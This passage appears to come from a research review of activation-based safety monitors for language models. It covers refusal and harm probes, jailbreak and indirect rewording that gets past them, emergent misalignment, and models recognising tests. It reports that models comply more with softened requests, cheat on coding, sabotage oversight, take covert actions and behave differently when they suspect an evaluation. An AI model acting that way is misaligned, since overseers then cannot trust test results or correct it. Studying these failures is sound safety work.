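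Seven harmful replies are a weak basis for any comparison, however. When the researchers stored Gemma's weights in 8 bits instead of 16, the number fell to one (0.3%), and with 4 bits it was seven again. SafetyAUC barely changed in either case.

A second internal score was even harder to compare between the two models. Prosvirnin and colleagues built it in the same way from words that suggest compliance, such as "sure" and "step". It was 0.662 for Gemma and 0.242 for Qwen3-8B, so Gemma had more of these words available for forbidden requests than for harmless ones. Despite this score, Gemma refused nearly all of the forbidden requests. The researchers' explanation is that polite refusals and redirections use much of the same vocabulary. The same words can thus accompany opposite behavior in different models, and a separate fit for each model is meant to account for such differences.

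### Two models altered in known directions

Prosvirnin and colleagues included two versions of Qwen3-4B, the abliterated model and SafeRL, as reference points, because a good measure should fall when someone weakens a model's safety and rise when someone strengthens it. In the abliterated version, SafetyAUC fell from 0.973 to 0.593, and the average number of safety words on forbidden requests dropped from 442 to about 19. In SafeRL, SafetyAUC rose by only 0.003, well within the sampling error. The original model's score was already so close to the maximum of 1 that it had almost no room to rise.

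SafetyAUC fell in the abliterated version, whereas Messenger found almost the same separation in Gemma's abliterated version as in the original. The two results come from different models and different measures. Messenger looked for any direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. SafetyAUC uses a list of safety words that includes refusal vocabulary, such as "cannot" and "apologize", so it may fall simply because a model is no longer about to refuse, even if it still represents the request as harmful.

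The researchers also compared each model with compressed versions of itself. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. Storing them in 4 bits lowered it by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B, the largest drop in the study, but harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. That is a difference of about five replies, so it may be noise. Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend holding back a compressed model for further work or testing if its SafetyAUC falls by a statistically significant amount. This may be a sensible precaution, but their data don't show that such a decline predicts more harmful replies.

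The word list is also a weakness because it contains only word forms that appeared in the readings of the six tested models. A model from another family might represent danger in words that aren't on the list.

### From whole models to single requests

One score per model can't show whether the signal predicts which requests a model will comply with. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested this on 100 harmful requests, each worded once plainly and once to get past a model's safeguards. They trained an internal score to separate harmful from harmless prompts and then generated real replies. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the altered wording raised the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

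Among the 100 altered requests, the score tended to be lower for the 27 that succeeded than for the 73 that failed. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), and the reversal held on three target models. This is a serious fault in a filter that blocks high-scoring requests. With a threshold intended to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 42.5% of the failed attempts but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

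The same result is more encouraging for anchoring, which assumes that the curve slopes downward. Reading the score in that direction changes its AUROC from 0.220 to 0.780, which is a fairly strong within-model relation. Luo and colleagues present the result as a failure because they were evaluating the score as a filter.

A new readout, trained on the same internal features to predict whether the model would actually produce a harmful reply, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on requests left out of training. The AUROC was 0.875 when a whole type of wording was left out of training, and 0.725 on a second collection of requests, where the best text classifier reached 0.651. Fitting to behavior thus worked much better than fitting to the harmfulness of the prompt, but the advantage shrank on less familiar material. The first two figures come from a small set of requests, few of which drew a harmful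 reply.

### Variants of one base model

Models are easier to compare when they are all fine-tuned from the same original. The variants have the same number of layers and the same width, and brief fine-tuning leaves most of their weights close to the original values, so a direction found in the original usually still exists in each variant. Researchers can also measure how far each variant's reading has moved from the original's, so the reading's arbitrary zero point cancels out. Comparisons between Gemma and Qwen lack these advantages because the two don't come from the same original model.

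Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this advantage at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in narrow fields such as health advice, car maintenance and computer code. Many of the copies trained on incorrect answers behaved badly on unrelated questions, which is the emergent misalignment described earlier. The researchers sampled each copy's replies to 44 open-ended questions and used a GPT-4o grader to calculate a misalignment score, which was the share of replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

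To find an internal counterpart, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after training on incorrect answers, then tested the candidates by steering. The feature that stood out responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned replies, and steering misaligned copies away from it suppressed such replies. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones.

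The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned copies. A feature chosen this way will tend to separate those same copies well. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the feature affects behavior. But the researchers did not fit a curve from the feature's activity to the misalignment score, so they could sort copies into two groups but had no estimate of how often a given copy would misbehave.

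A further experiment varied the share of incorrect answers in the training data. The feature became clearly more active at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that such features could become an early warning system during training. An anchored curve fitted to the measured scores would instead assign a misbehavior rate near zero to the early increase, because the copies with that reading had not misbehaved in the test.

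Some evidence suggests that the early increase can matter. The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This is one case, and a small rise at 5% incorrect data could still be a harmless trace of the training material.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a relatively easy problem. They already knew which misbehavior to look for, a grader could easily recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. The change associated with misalignment was therefore likely among the largest changes inside the model. A new generation of a commercial model differs from the last one in far more ways, and its developer may not know what misbehavior to expect.

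Later work suggests that an indicator based only on the toxic persona feature would miss part of the change in misaligned copies. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that these copies also had reduced activity in other features, and that restoring activity in some of those features brought the copies back toward good behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones nearly to their baseline. This shows that related features influence behavior in several models, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing their activity across models.

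A shared origin makes the readings comparable, but the signal can still miss a large change in behavior, as it did in the fine-tuned Llama from Messenger's study.

### A separate fit for each model

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) come closest to anchoring in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tracked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B during fine-tuning and, for each model separately, fitted an internal signal to the share of misaligned replies. They measured misalignment on open-ended questions rather than compliance with harmful requests, and each data point is a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) rather than a single request.

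The signal consists of seven numbers, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers gave the original model instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed

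change along a trait = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d* / ‖*h*₀‖,

where *h*ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k*, *h*₀ is the average before fine-tuning, *d* is the trait's direction with length 1, and ‖*h*₀‖ is the length of *h*₀. The division was necessary because that length varied about 80-fold between the models.

GPT-4o graded the model's replies at each checkpoint. After removing refusals, code and incoherent text, the researchers calculated the misalignment rate as the share of replies with an alignment score below 30. They fitted the seven changes to this rate on four training datasets and tested the fit on three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if its measured rate was above 6%, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%. Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were dangerous.

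The researchers tried several types of fit, including ridge regression, which assumes a straight-line relation and penalizes large coefficients, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can follow more complicated relations. They also compared the seven traits with simpler signals, including a persona vector for evil. A persona vector is a direction for a single character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character.

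| Signal | Fit | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Persona vector | ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Overall size of the change | random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The best version missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints. But with ridge regression, the seven traits had about the same AUROC as the single persona vector and missed more dangerous checkpoints, so their advantage depends heavily on the type of fit. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, and neighboring checkpoints in a run are very similar. Resampling whole runs still puts the random forest's miss rate at 3.6% at most and its false-alarm rate at 4.4% at most.

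A matched experiment found that the seven numbers together captured something more specific than how much a model had changed. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The dangerous versions ended with misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the harmless ones with less than 0.5%. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints in the experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the others.

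The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the measured rate crossed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a fast way to decide when to run the full behavioral test.

The most direct evidence for fitting each model separately comes from two models with 14 billion parameters. The researchers first applied a fit from the smaller models without any new behavioral data. It worked well for Microsoft's Phi-4, but for Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and ridge regression missed 34.5%. After the researchers refitted the random forest to Qwen 14B's own behavior, using the same signal, it missed 16.4%. Because only one of the two models needed refitting, a developer couldn't safely skip it for a new model.

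The importance of each trait also varied between models. When the researchers ranked the traits by their contribution to the prediction, the median rank correlation between two models was 0.04. Using the same weights for every model would therefore make little sense, even though the seven directions have the same names in each.

A new fit needs examples of the behavior it is supposed to predict. The monitor still worked, with a miss rate of 7.6%, when the researchers removed all the harmful-advice data from the fitting set. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, the last remaining source that made all four models dangerous, the miss rate rose to 68%.

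The small models had learned through add-on weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones.

Refitting the monitor did not always help. If a model was already misaligned when monitoring began, the monitor failed to detect the misalignment, and refitting it with new behavioral data did not restore a comparable balance between missed cases and false alarms. The signal measures movement away from the starting point, so a model that starts out misaligned may have little further to move.

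Qwen 2.5 14B belongs to the same generation as the 7B model in the fitting set, so the transfer test varied model size but not generation. Measuring a safety trend would require comparing successive generations of a developer's models, and none of the studies described here fitted an indicator to them.

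## Whether the signal judges the request or copies the model's decision

Anchoring favors whichever internal signal best predicts a model's behavior, and the best predictor may be a decision the model has already made. Just before a model replies, its activations largely determine whether it will begin with a refusal. A probe that detects this decision will fit the model's behavior closely, but it will also share the model's mistakes. If persuasive wording gets the model to answer a harmful request, the same wording lowers the probe's reading. A signal that measures how harmful the request is, regardless of what the model is about to do, could expose such mistakes. But it would probably predict the model's behavior less well, so a researcher who chose signals by their fit would tend to discard it.

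### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that models contain both kinds of signal. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded each model's activations at the two positions described earlier, the end of the instruction and the end of the fixed formatting tokens just before the reply.

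At each position, the researchers computed two average activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to requests that the model handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them.

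Zhao and colleagues also took a direction from each position and added it to the activations of harmless requests. Both directions caused refusals, so this test did not distinguish them. They therefore added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is stronger evidence than the grouping because the two directions affected the same answer differently.

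Another of their arguments has held up less well. When they removed the formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes those tokens. Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models and found that the replies mostly became incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests the model seemed to accept rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these in which it actually complied fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 requests to 23.

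The separation also appears in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families and finds that the angle between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differ most in the late layers. Reblitz-Richardson found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with a cosine of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But refusal depended mainly on the harm signal in only two of the four models in that study (for GPT-OSS, the evidence was a correlation). This is another reason to fit each model separately.

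Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard on the earlier position. It uses the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at each layer and gives a new request the score

score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *μ*₊) − cos(*h*, *μ*₋)],

where *h* is the request's activations at the end of the instruction, *μ*₊ is the harmful average and *μ*₋ the harmless one. Suppose a model has two layers, with cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 to the harmful averages and 0.60 and 0.75 to the harmless ones. The differences are 0.20 and −0.05, so the score is 0.075. Latent Guard flags every request with a score above zero, including this one.

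The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text. Of the persuasive harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, Latent Guard caught 75% and Llama Guard 3 caught 18%. Of the harmful requests inside ready-made jailbreak templates, Latent Guard caught 54% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. The comparison included harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, but none in persuasive or jailbreak wording, so it did not measure how many of those Latent Guard would flag.

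Latent Guard's score also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models to accept harmful requests. This stability is useful because a monitor can keep working after the model's refusals fail. But an anchored curve would need a new fit, as it would for Messenger's abliterated Gemma.

### A test on requests where two models disagree

Mishra and colleagues asked which kind of signal a monitor actually measures. They tested 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, with up to 32 billion parameters, and 38 readers. A reader is one way of turning activations into a score, such as Latent Guard, a linear probe or a small neural network, with a particular training set and at one of the two positions. They describe any such score as a mixture:

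score = *a* × judgment + *b* × plan + noise.

The judgment depends on features of the request that make it harmful, such as its topic and the act requested. The plan rises with the probability that this particular model will refuse. A score is faithful, in their terms, if the judgment dominates it. Nobody can calculate *a* and *b* directly, because the plan depends on many of the same features as the judgment. Ordinary detection tests don't help either, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a score does well whether the judgment or the plan dominates it.

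One check is whether a score ranks the harmful requests that a model refused above the harmful ones that it answered. When measured at the end of the instruction, Latent Guard's score did this with a median AUROC of 0.71. But a classifier given only the text of the request reached 0.62. Some requests look more harmful than others, and models in general refuse those more often. When the researchers compared only requests that equally many other models had refused, Latent Guard's AUROC fell to 0.59. When the score was measured just before the reply, the same comparison lowered the AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.76.

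Their main test uses only the requests that one of two models refused and the other answered. Let *π*_A be the AUROC with which model A's score ranks the requests A refused above those it answered, and *π*_B the same figure for model B. The disagreement statistic is

*Π* = *π*_A + *π*_B − 1.

On every request, one model refused and the other answered. If the two scores rank the requests in the same order, the better A's score predicts A's refusals, the worse B's score predicts B's. The two AUROCs then add up to 1, and *Π* is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both AUROCs are above 0.5 and *Π* is positive.

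In this invented example of the calculation, models A and B disagree on four requests. The last two columns give two possible sets of scores for B.

| Request | Refused by | A's score | B's score if both share one judgment | B's score if it follows B's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Pairing each request that A refused with each one it answered gives four pairs. A's score ranks the refused request higher in three of them, so *π*_A is 0.75. If B's score reflects the shared judgment, it ranks the request that B refused higher in only one of four pairs, so *π*_B is 0.25 and *Π* is 0. If it reflects B's own plan, it ranks the refused request higher in three of four, so *π*_B is 0.75 and *Π* is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

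*Π* is calculated only from AUROCs, so the models' signals don't need a common unit. In practice, even a signal that reflects only the model's planned response scores well below 1, partly because the labels contain errors. Mishra and colleagues use as a reference point the probability that a model's reply starts with a typical refusal word, which had a *Π* of 0.45.

On 1,048 requests, Latent Guard had a median *Π* of 0.04 at the end of the instruction (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.23 just before the reply (0.19 to 0.25). Both measurements used the same formula and the same 200 training requests, so only the position explains the difference. In single layers at the later position, *Π* was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the model's depth and 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. Researchers who anchor the indicator to successive models should therefore keep both the position and the approximate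 depth fixed. Otherwise the indicator could measure the request in one model and the decision in the next.

A low *Π* doesn't prove that a score is a pure judgment, because a score that followed the model's plan would also pass the test if all models formed the same plan for a request. The judgment may also be shallow. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined detectors meant to check whether a situation breaks a stated rule. The detectors responded to a general sense of violation, and even a direction built to depend on the rule performed just as well after the researchers deleted the rule.

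Choosing a signal by how well it predicts behavior would favor the later position, where Latent Guard's median AUROC for the model's own refusals was 0.95 over all the requests, compared with 0.81 at the end of the instruction. Researchers who anchor several models on the same requests already have the readings and grades needed to calculate *Π*, so they can report it beside the fit.

### How many harmful requests each reading catches

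A faithful reading is useful as a check only if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 2,248 requests whose wording gave a misleading impression of whether they were harmful. The 1,712 harmful requests used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers, among other changes, and the 536 harmless ones used jailbreak wrappers or alarming words.

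The researchers treated each model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set each reader's threshold so that the reader flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught, median | Median gain over refusal | Models clearly above / below refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | | |
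| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | +7.4 points | 12 / 0 |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 22.5% | −10.2 points | 0 / 13 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 31.5% | −2.0 points | 1 / 1 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier (text only) | 32.7% | −0.4 points | 2 / 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 39.5% | +6.8 points | 9 / 2 |

The later reading's median gain is 7.4 points, based on 15 gains that were each calculated within one model. The gains range from −3.1 points in Llama-3-8B, which refused the most requests, to +16.3 in Gemma-3-27B. The median catch rate and the median refusal rate differ by 11.8 points, but that difference compares two different models, because the median catch rate is Gemma-3-4B's and the median refusal rate is Gemma-3-27B's.

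For Gemma-3-12B, the later reading caught about 14.6 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal did. The model refused 32.5% of the requests, and the reading caught 95% of those, a loss of 1.6 points. The reading also caught 24% of the requests that the model had answered, which added 16.2 points. But these answers were classified by the phrase rule, and the audit described earlier found that few such answers gave harmful help. Much of the gain may therefore come from refusals and near-refusals that the rule missed.

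Two more results suggest that the later reading measures the decision. Four readers built as refusal directions caught 40% to 45% of the harmful requests at this position, about as many as Latent Guard. Training the linear probe on more harm labels also made it worse. Its median gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points with 100 labelled examples of each class to −2.5 points with 2,000, and its *Π* fell by about half. If the activations before the reply contained a stronger judgment of harm that the probe could use, more labels should have improved it.

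The pattern held across the 38 readers. On the reworded requests, every reader with a *Π* of at least 0.25 beat refusal, by a median of 4 to 10 points. The others had a *Π* of 0.18 or less, gained at most 3 points and did not beat refusal consistently. So only readers coupled to the model's decision consistently beat refusal. Among the 30 readers not built as refusal directions, the rank correlation between *Π* and the gain was 0.83. It was only 0.43 at one position and 0.63 at the other, so much of the correlation reflects the difference between the two positions.

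Strong coupling alone did not make a signal better than refusal at catching harmful requests. The probability of a typical refusal word at the start of the reply had the highest *Π*, 0.49, but caught slightly fewer harmful requests than refusal did. The successful readers seem to measure how close the model is to refusing in more detail than this probability does.

An anchored signal with a good fit is therefore likely to be a graded version of the model's refusals. Unlike a yes-or-no test, it can distinguish a request that the model nearly refused from one that it answers readily. But it will miss harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer. Out of 750 persuasive harmful requests, Mishra and colleagues counted those that a model answered and that neither Llama Guard 3 nor Latent Guard, at either position, flagged. There were 366 for Llama-3-8B, 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568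 for Qwen3-8B.

### Results on the requests a model answers

Karne measured the problem more directly by testing monitors separately on requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of 647 harmful requests in indirect wording but only 12 in blunt wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer as harmful when they judged it against the original request, so the model was not just answering milder questions.

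Karne tested three internal monitors on Gemma, with thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The attention probe in the table reads every token and learns which ones to weight most. The figures are for indirect wording.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
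| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

All three monitors caught refused harmful requests about three times as often as answered ones. Their AUROC for separating harmful requests from ordinary prompts was still between 0.83 and 0.92, so this gap was hard to see from that standard measure.

Four classifiers that saw only the text, not Gemma's activations, had the same weakness, with ratios from 1.1 to 6.4. Copying Gemma's decision therefore can't be the only cause. Karne attributes the gap to wording that both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. One experiment tested Qwen3Guard, a text classifier from Alibaba, on the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt wording to Qwen3Guard's activations raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%, without changing the text. A direction learned only from harmless requests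 raised it to 96%. This is one intervention in one classifier, but it shows how bluntness alone can change a verdict.

A reading can therefore be independent of the model's decision and still fail on the same requests as the model, because both depend on how the request is worded. Mishra and colleagues accept this explanation for readings taken at the end of the instruction. They argue that readings taken just before the reply fail on the same requests as the model because those readings measure the decision itself.

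Low readings on answered requests are useful for anchoring, as they were in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. For indirectly worded requests, the average harm reading was 1.2 standard deviations above ordinary prompts when Gemma answered and 3.1 when it refused. However, the curve changes with the wording. Karne's published shares are enough to calculate how often Gemma answered requests on either side of Latent Guard's threshold.

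| Wording | Answered, reading below the threshold | Answered, reading above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | about 71% | about 29% |
| Direct | about 29% | about 4% |
| Blunt | about 12% | about 0.4% |

Each row contains the same 647 requests, scored by the eight-response rule described earlier. The last row is rough because it contains only 12 answered requests. Still, a researcher who fitted a curve to blunt requests would expect Gemma to answer about 12% of requests with a low harm reading, but Gemma answers about 71% of them when the wording is indirect. The harm reading falls when the wording softens, but not by enough to account for the rise in compliance. The fitting set therefore has to include indirect requests in roughly the proportion the developer expects in use.

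A refusal reading taken just before the reply was clearly better than the harm reading at predicting whether Gemma would answer. When requests were worded indirectly, 94% of the refused ones and 27% of the answered ones were above the refusal reading's threshold. This means Gemma answered about 93% of the requests below the threshold and 24% of those above it, compared with 71% and 29% for the harm reading.

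An anchored decision reading can estimate how often a model complies with a set of harmful requests, but it can't find harmful requests among ordinary ones. The threshold was set so that 99% of ordinary prompts fall below it, and so do most of the harmful requests that Gemma answered. A low refusal reading therefore means a high chance of harmful compliance only if the request is already known to be harmful.

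### How far the objection reaches

A signal that copies the model's decision is good enough for some purposes. Mishra and colleagues recommend using a refusal direction just before the reply to estimate early, and with little compute, whether a model will refuse. Estimating compliance over a large pool of ungraded requests also requires only a signal that predicts behavior well. But a low anchored average from such a signal is not separate evidence of safety, because the indicator and the behavioral test measure the same decision.

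Readings independent of the decision did better in some cases, including on harmless requests with alarming words. When the researchers set the thresholds on these requests alone, a linear probe at the end of the instruction caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal did. A sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same 2,000 examples per class gained only 3 points, so the activations contained information that this classifier did not extract from the text. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the median model refused 4% of them. The training examples included many alarming but harmless requests, which would have helped on this test.

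Persuasive wording gives stronger evidence that the signal is independent of the model's decision. The models refused only about 5% of the persuasive harmful requests, while most of the activation readers caught more, up to 26% at the end of the instruction. The linear probe also ranked harm in these requests better than the sentence-embedding classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 in AUROC. On requests with slang, misspellings and similar changes, refusal did better than most readers. It caught 65%, while most readers at the end of the instruction caught between 30% and 62%. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of requests, and a single figure for what a signal adds to behavior can hide a benefit on one type. Researchers who anchor a signal should report its gain for each type of wording.

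The study also doesn't rule out better monitors. Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple readers at two positions, on models with at most 32 billion parameters. They did not test attention probes or probes that combine several positions. Karne tested attention probes on a model with 31 billion parameters and found the same gap between refused and answered requests as for the linear probe. That makes it less likely that a richer probe is enough on its own, but Karne's result comes from a single model and uses a different measure. Neither study shows what the activations of much larger models contain.

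Better behavioral labels could change the conclusion too. Mishra and colleagues say their interpretation would be wrong if judging full replies showed that most of the answers flagged by the later reading were real compliance. The reading would then be detecting harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse. For readings at the end of the instruction, better labels would probably make the comparison with refusal less favorable, because refusal would catch a larger share of harmful requests.

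A detector that is separate from the model can catch many of the harmful requests that the model misses. On the reworded requests, a commercial decision model called Jev, which reads only the text, caught 67% of the harmful ones at the same false-alarm rate, including about half of those that the models had answered. Jev needs a paid call for every request, and its developer has not published its size or training data. Karne improved an open detector, Qwen3Guard, by fine-tuning it on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. It then caught 89% of the answered indirect requests, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless requests that contained alarming words. Karne did not train any internal probes this way, so it is unclear whether the method would work for them.

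A developer could combine a detector of this kind with an anchored decision reading. The detector would estimate the probability that a request is harmful, and the anchored curve would estimate the probability that the model complies if the request is harmful. If those probabilities were 50% and 90%, the chance of harmful compliance would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The accuracy of this result depends on both estimates, and the curve would have to come from harmful requests similar to those the detector finds in real traffic, including indirect ones.

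## Harmful behavior that the tests do not bring out

An anchored curve comes from test requests, but developers want to know how a model behaves in use. The curve carries over only if the same reading implies the same behavior in both settings:

P(*y* = 1 | *z*, test) = P(*y* = 1 | *z*, use).

This condition fails when something other than the reading changes the model's behavior between test and use. A difference in the readings alone doesn't break it, as in the earlier example of mild and blatant requests. Grading more test responses doesn't reveal such a failure, because they all come from the test setting.

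### Models that recognize a test

Test recognition means that a model represents, whether or not it says so, that someone is evaluating it. Researchers can count how often a model writes that a scenario looks like a test, but to find recognition it doesn't write down, they have to read its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their employer, Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

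Researchers trained two copies of the model together. The first copy turns the activations at one token into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training mainly rewards accurate rebuilding, so the texts can contain false statements. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the texts are right about general topics 64% of the time and about specific quotes or numbers only 24%.

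To measure recognition, the researchers drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a text for each token. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if a grader found that at least one of its 50 texts referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Recognition of being tested exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written recognition exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, in which the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports recognition rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified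 and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

However, recognition was far from universal. Nine of the 16 evaluations measure capabilities such as coding, where recognizing the test may not affect safety. In a separate analysis of nine alignment evaluations from the model's pre-release audit, six showed almost no recognition, written or silent.

These percentages can't be used to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test. A transcript counts if the grader flags even one of its 50 texts, so small errors have a large effect. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count by mistake. The method can also miss cases where the model recognizes a test. In the blackmail evaluation, it found less recognition than the model had put in writing, because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the short passage about a test.

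Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparisons, and two experiments support that use. Adding a direction that represents being tested to the model's activations raised measured recognition in all six evaluations, and subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical spectrum into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured recognition stayed the same or fell in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

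A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for anchoring only if it changes the model's behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organization, tested this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested and less frequent when they added them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. They also found that safety training made models write more often that they were being tested, so the same training can improve both a model's test results and its ability to recognize tests.

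The experiment measured covert actions, not compliance with harmful requests. A direct request for a bomb recipe looks much the same in a test and in real use, so recognizing a test may have less effect on whether a model complies. It could even make a model more likely to comply, if the model treats the request as an exercise without consequences.

### A falling test rate with no change in use

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and with 12% otherwise. If *t* is the share of requests that it takes for a test, then

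compliance rate = 2% × *t* + 12% × (1 − *t*).

The model also wrongly suspects that it is being tested in 5% of real use. Its successor behaves identically, except that it recognizes more of the tests.

| | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it suspects | 80% | 95% |
| Compliance rate in tests | 4% | 2.5% |
| Share of real use in which it suspects a test | 5% | 5% |
| Compliance rate in use | 11.5% | 11.5% |

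The measured rate and the anchored average both fall by more than a third, but the successor is no safer in use. The harm readings may show no problem. At a reading where the model complies 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 12% of the time otherwise, the two settings need intercepts that differ by about 1.9, even though *z* is the same.

An obvious correction is to fit the curve only to responses in which the model shows no recognition. With 1,000 independent responses from the successor, that leaves about 50, of which 6 are harmful. The resulting estimate of 12% would be right on average but would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The correction also depends on finding nearly all the recognized tests. If the recognition measure missed a fifth of them, 190 responses to recognized tests would remain in the sample, about 4 of them harmful. The estimate would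 then be about 10 out of 240, or 4%, still far below the true 12%.

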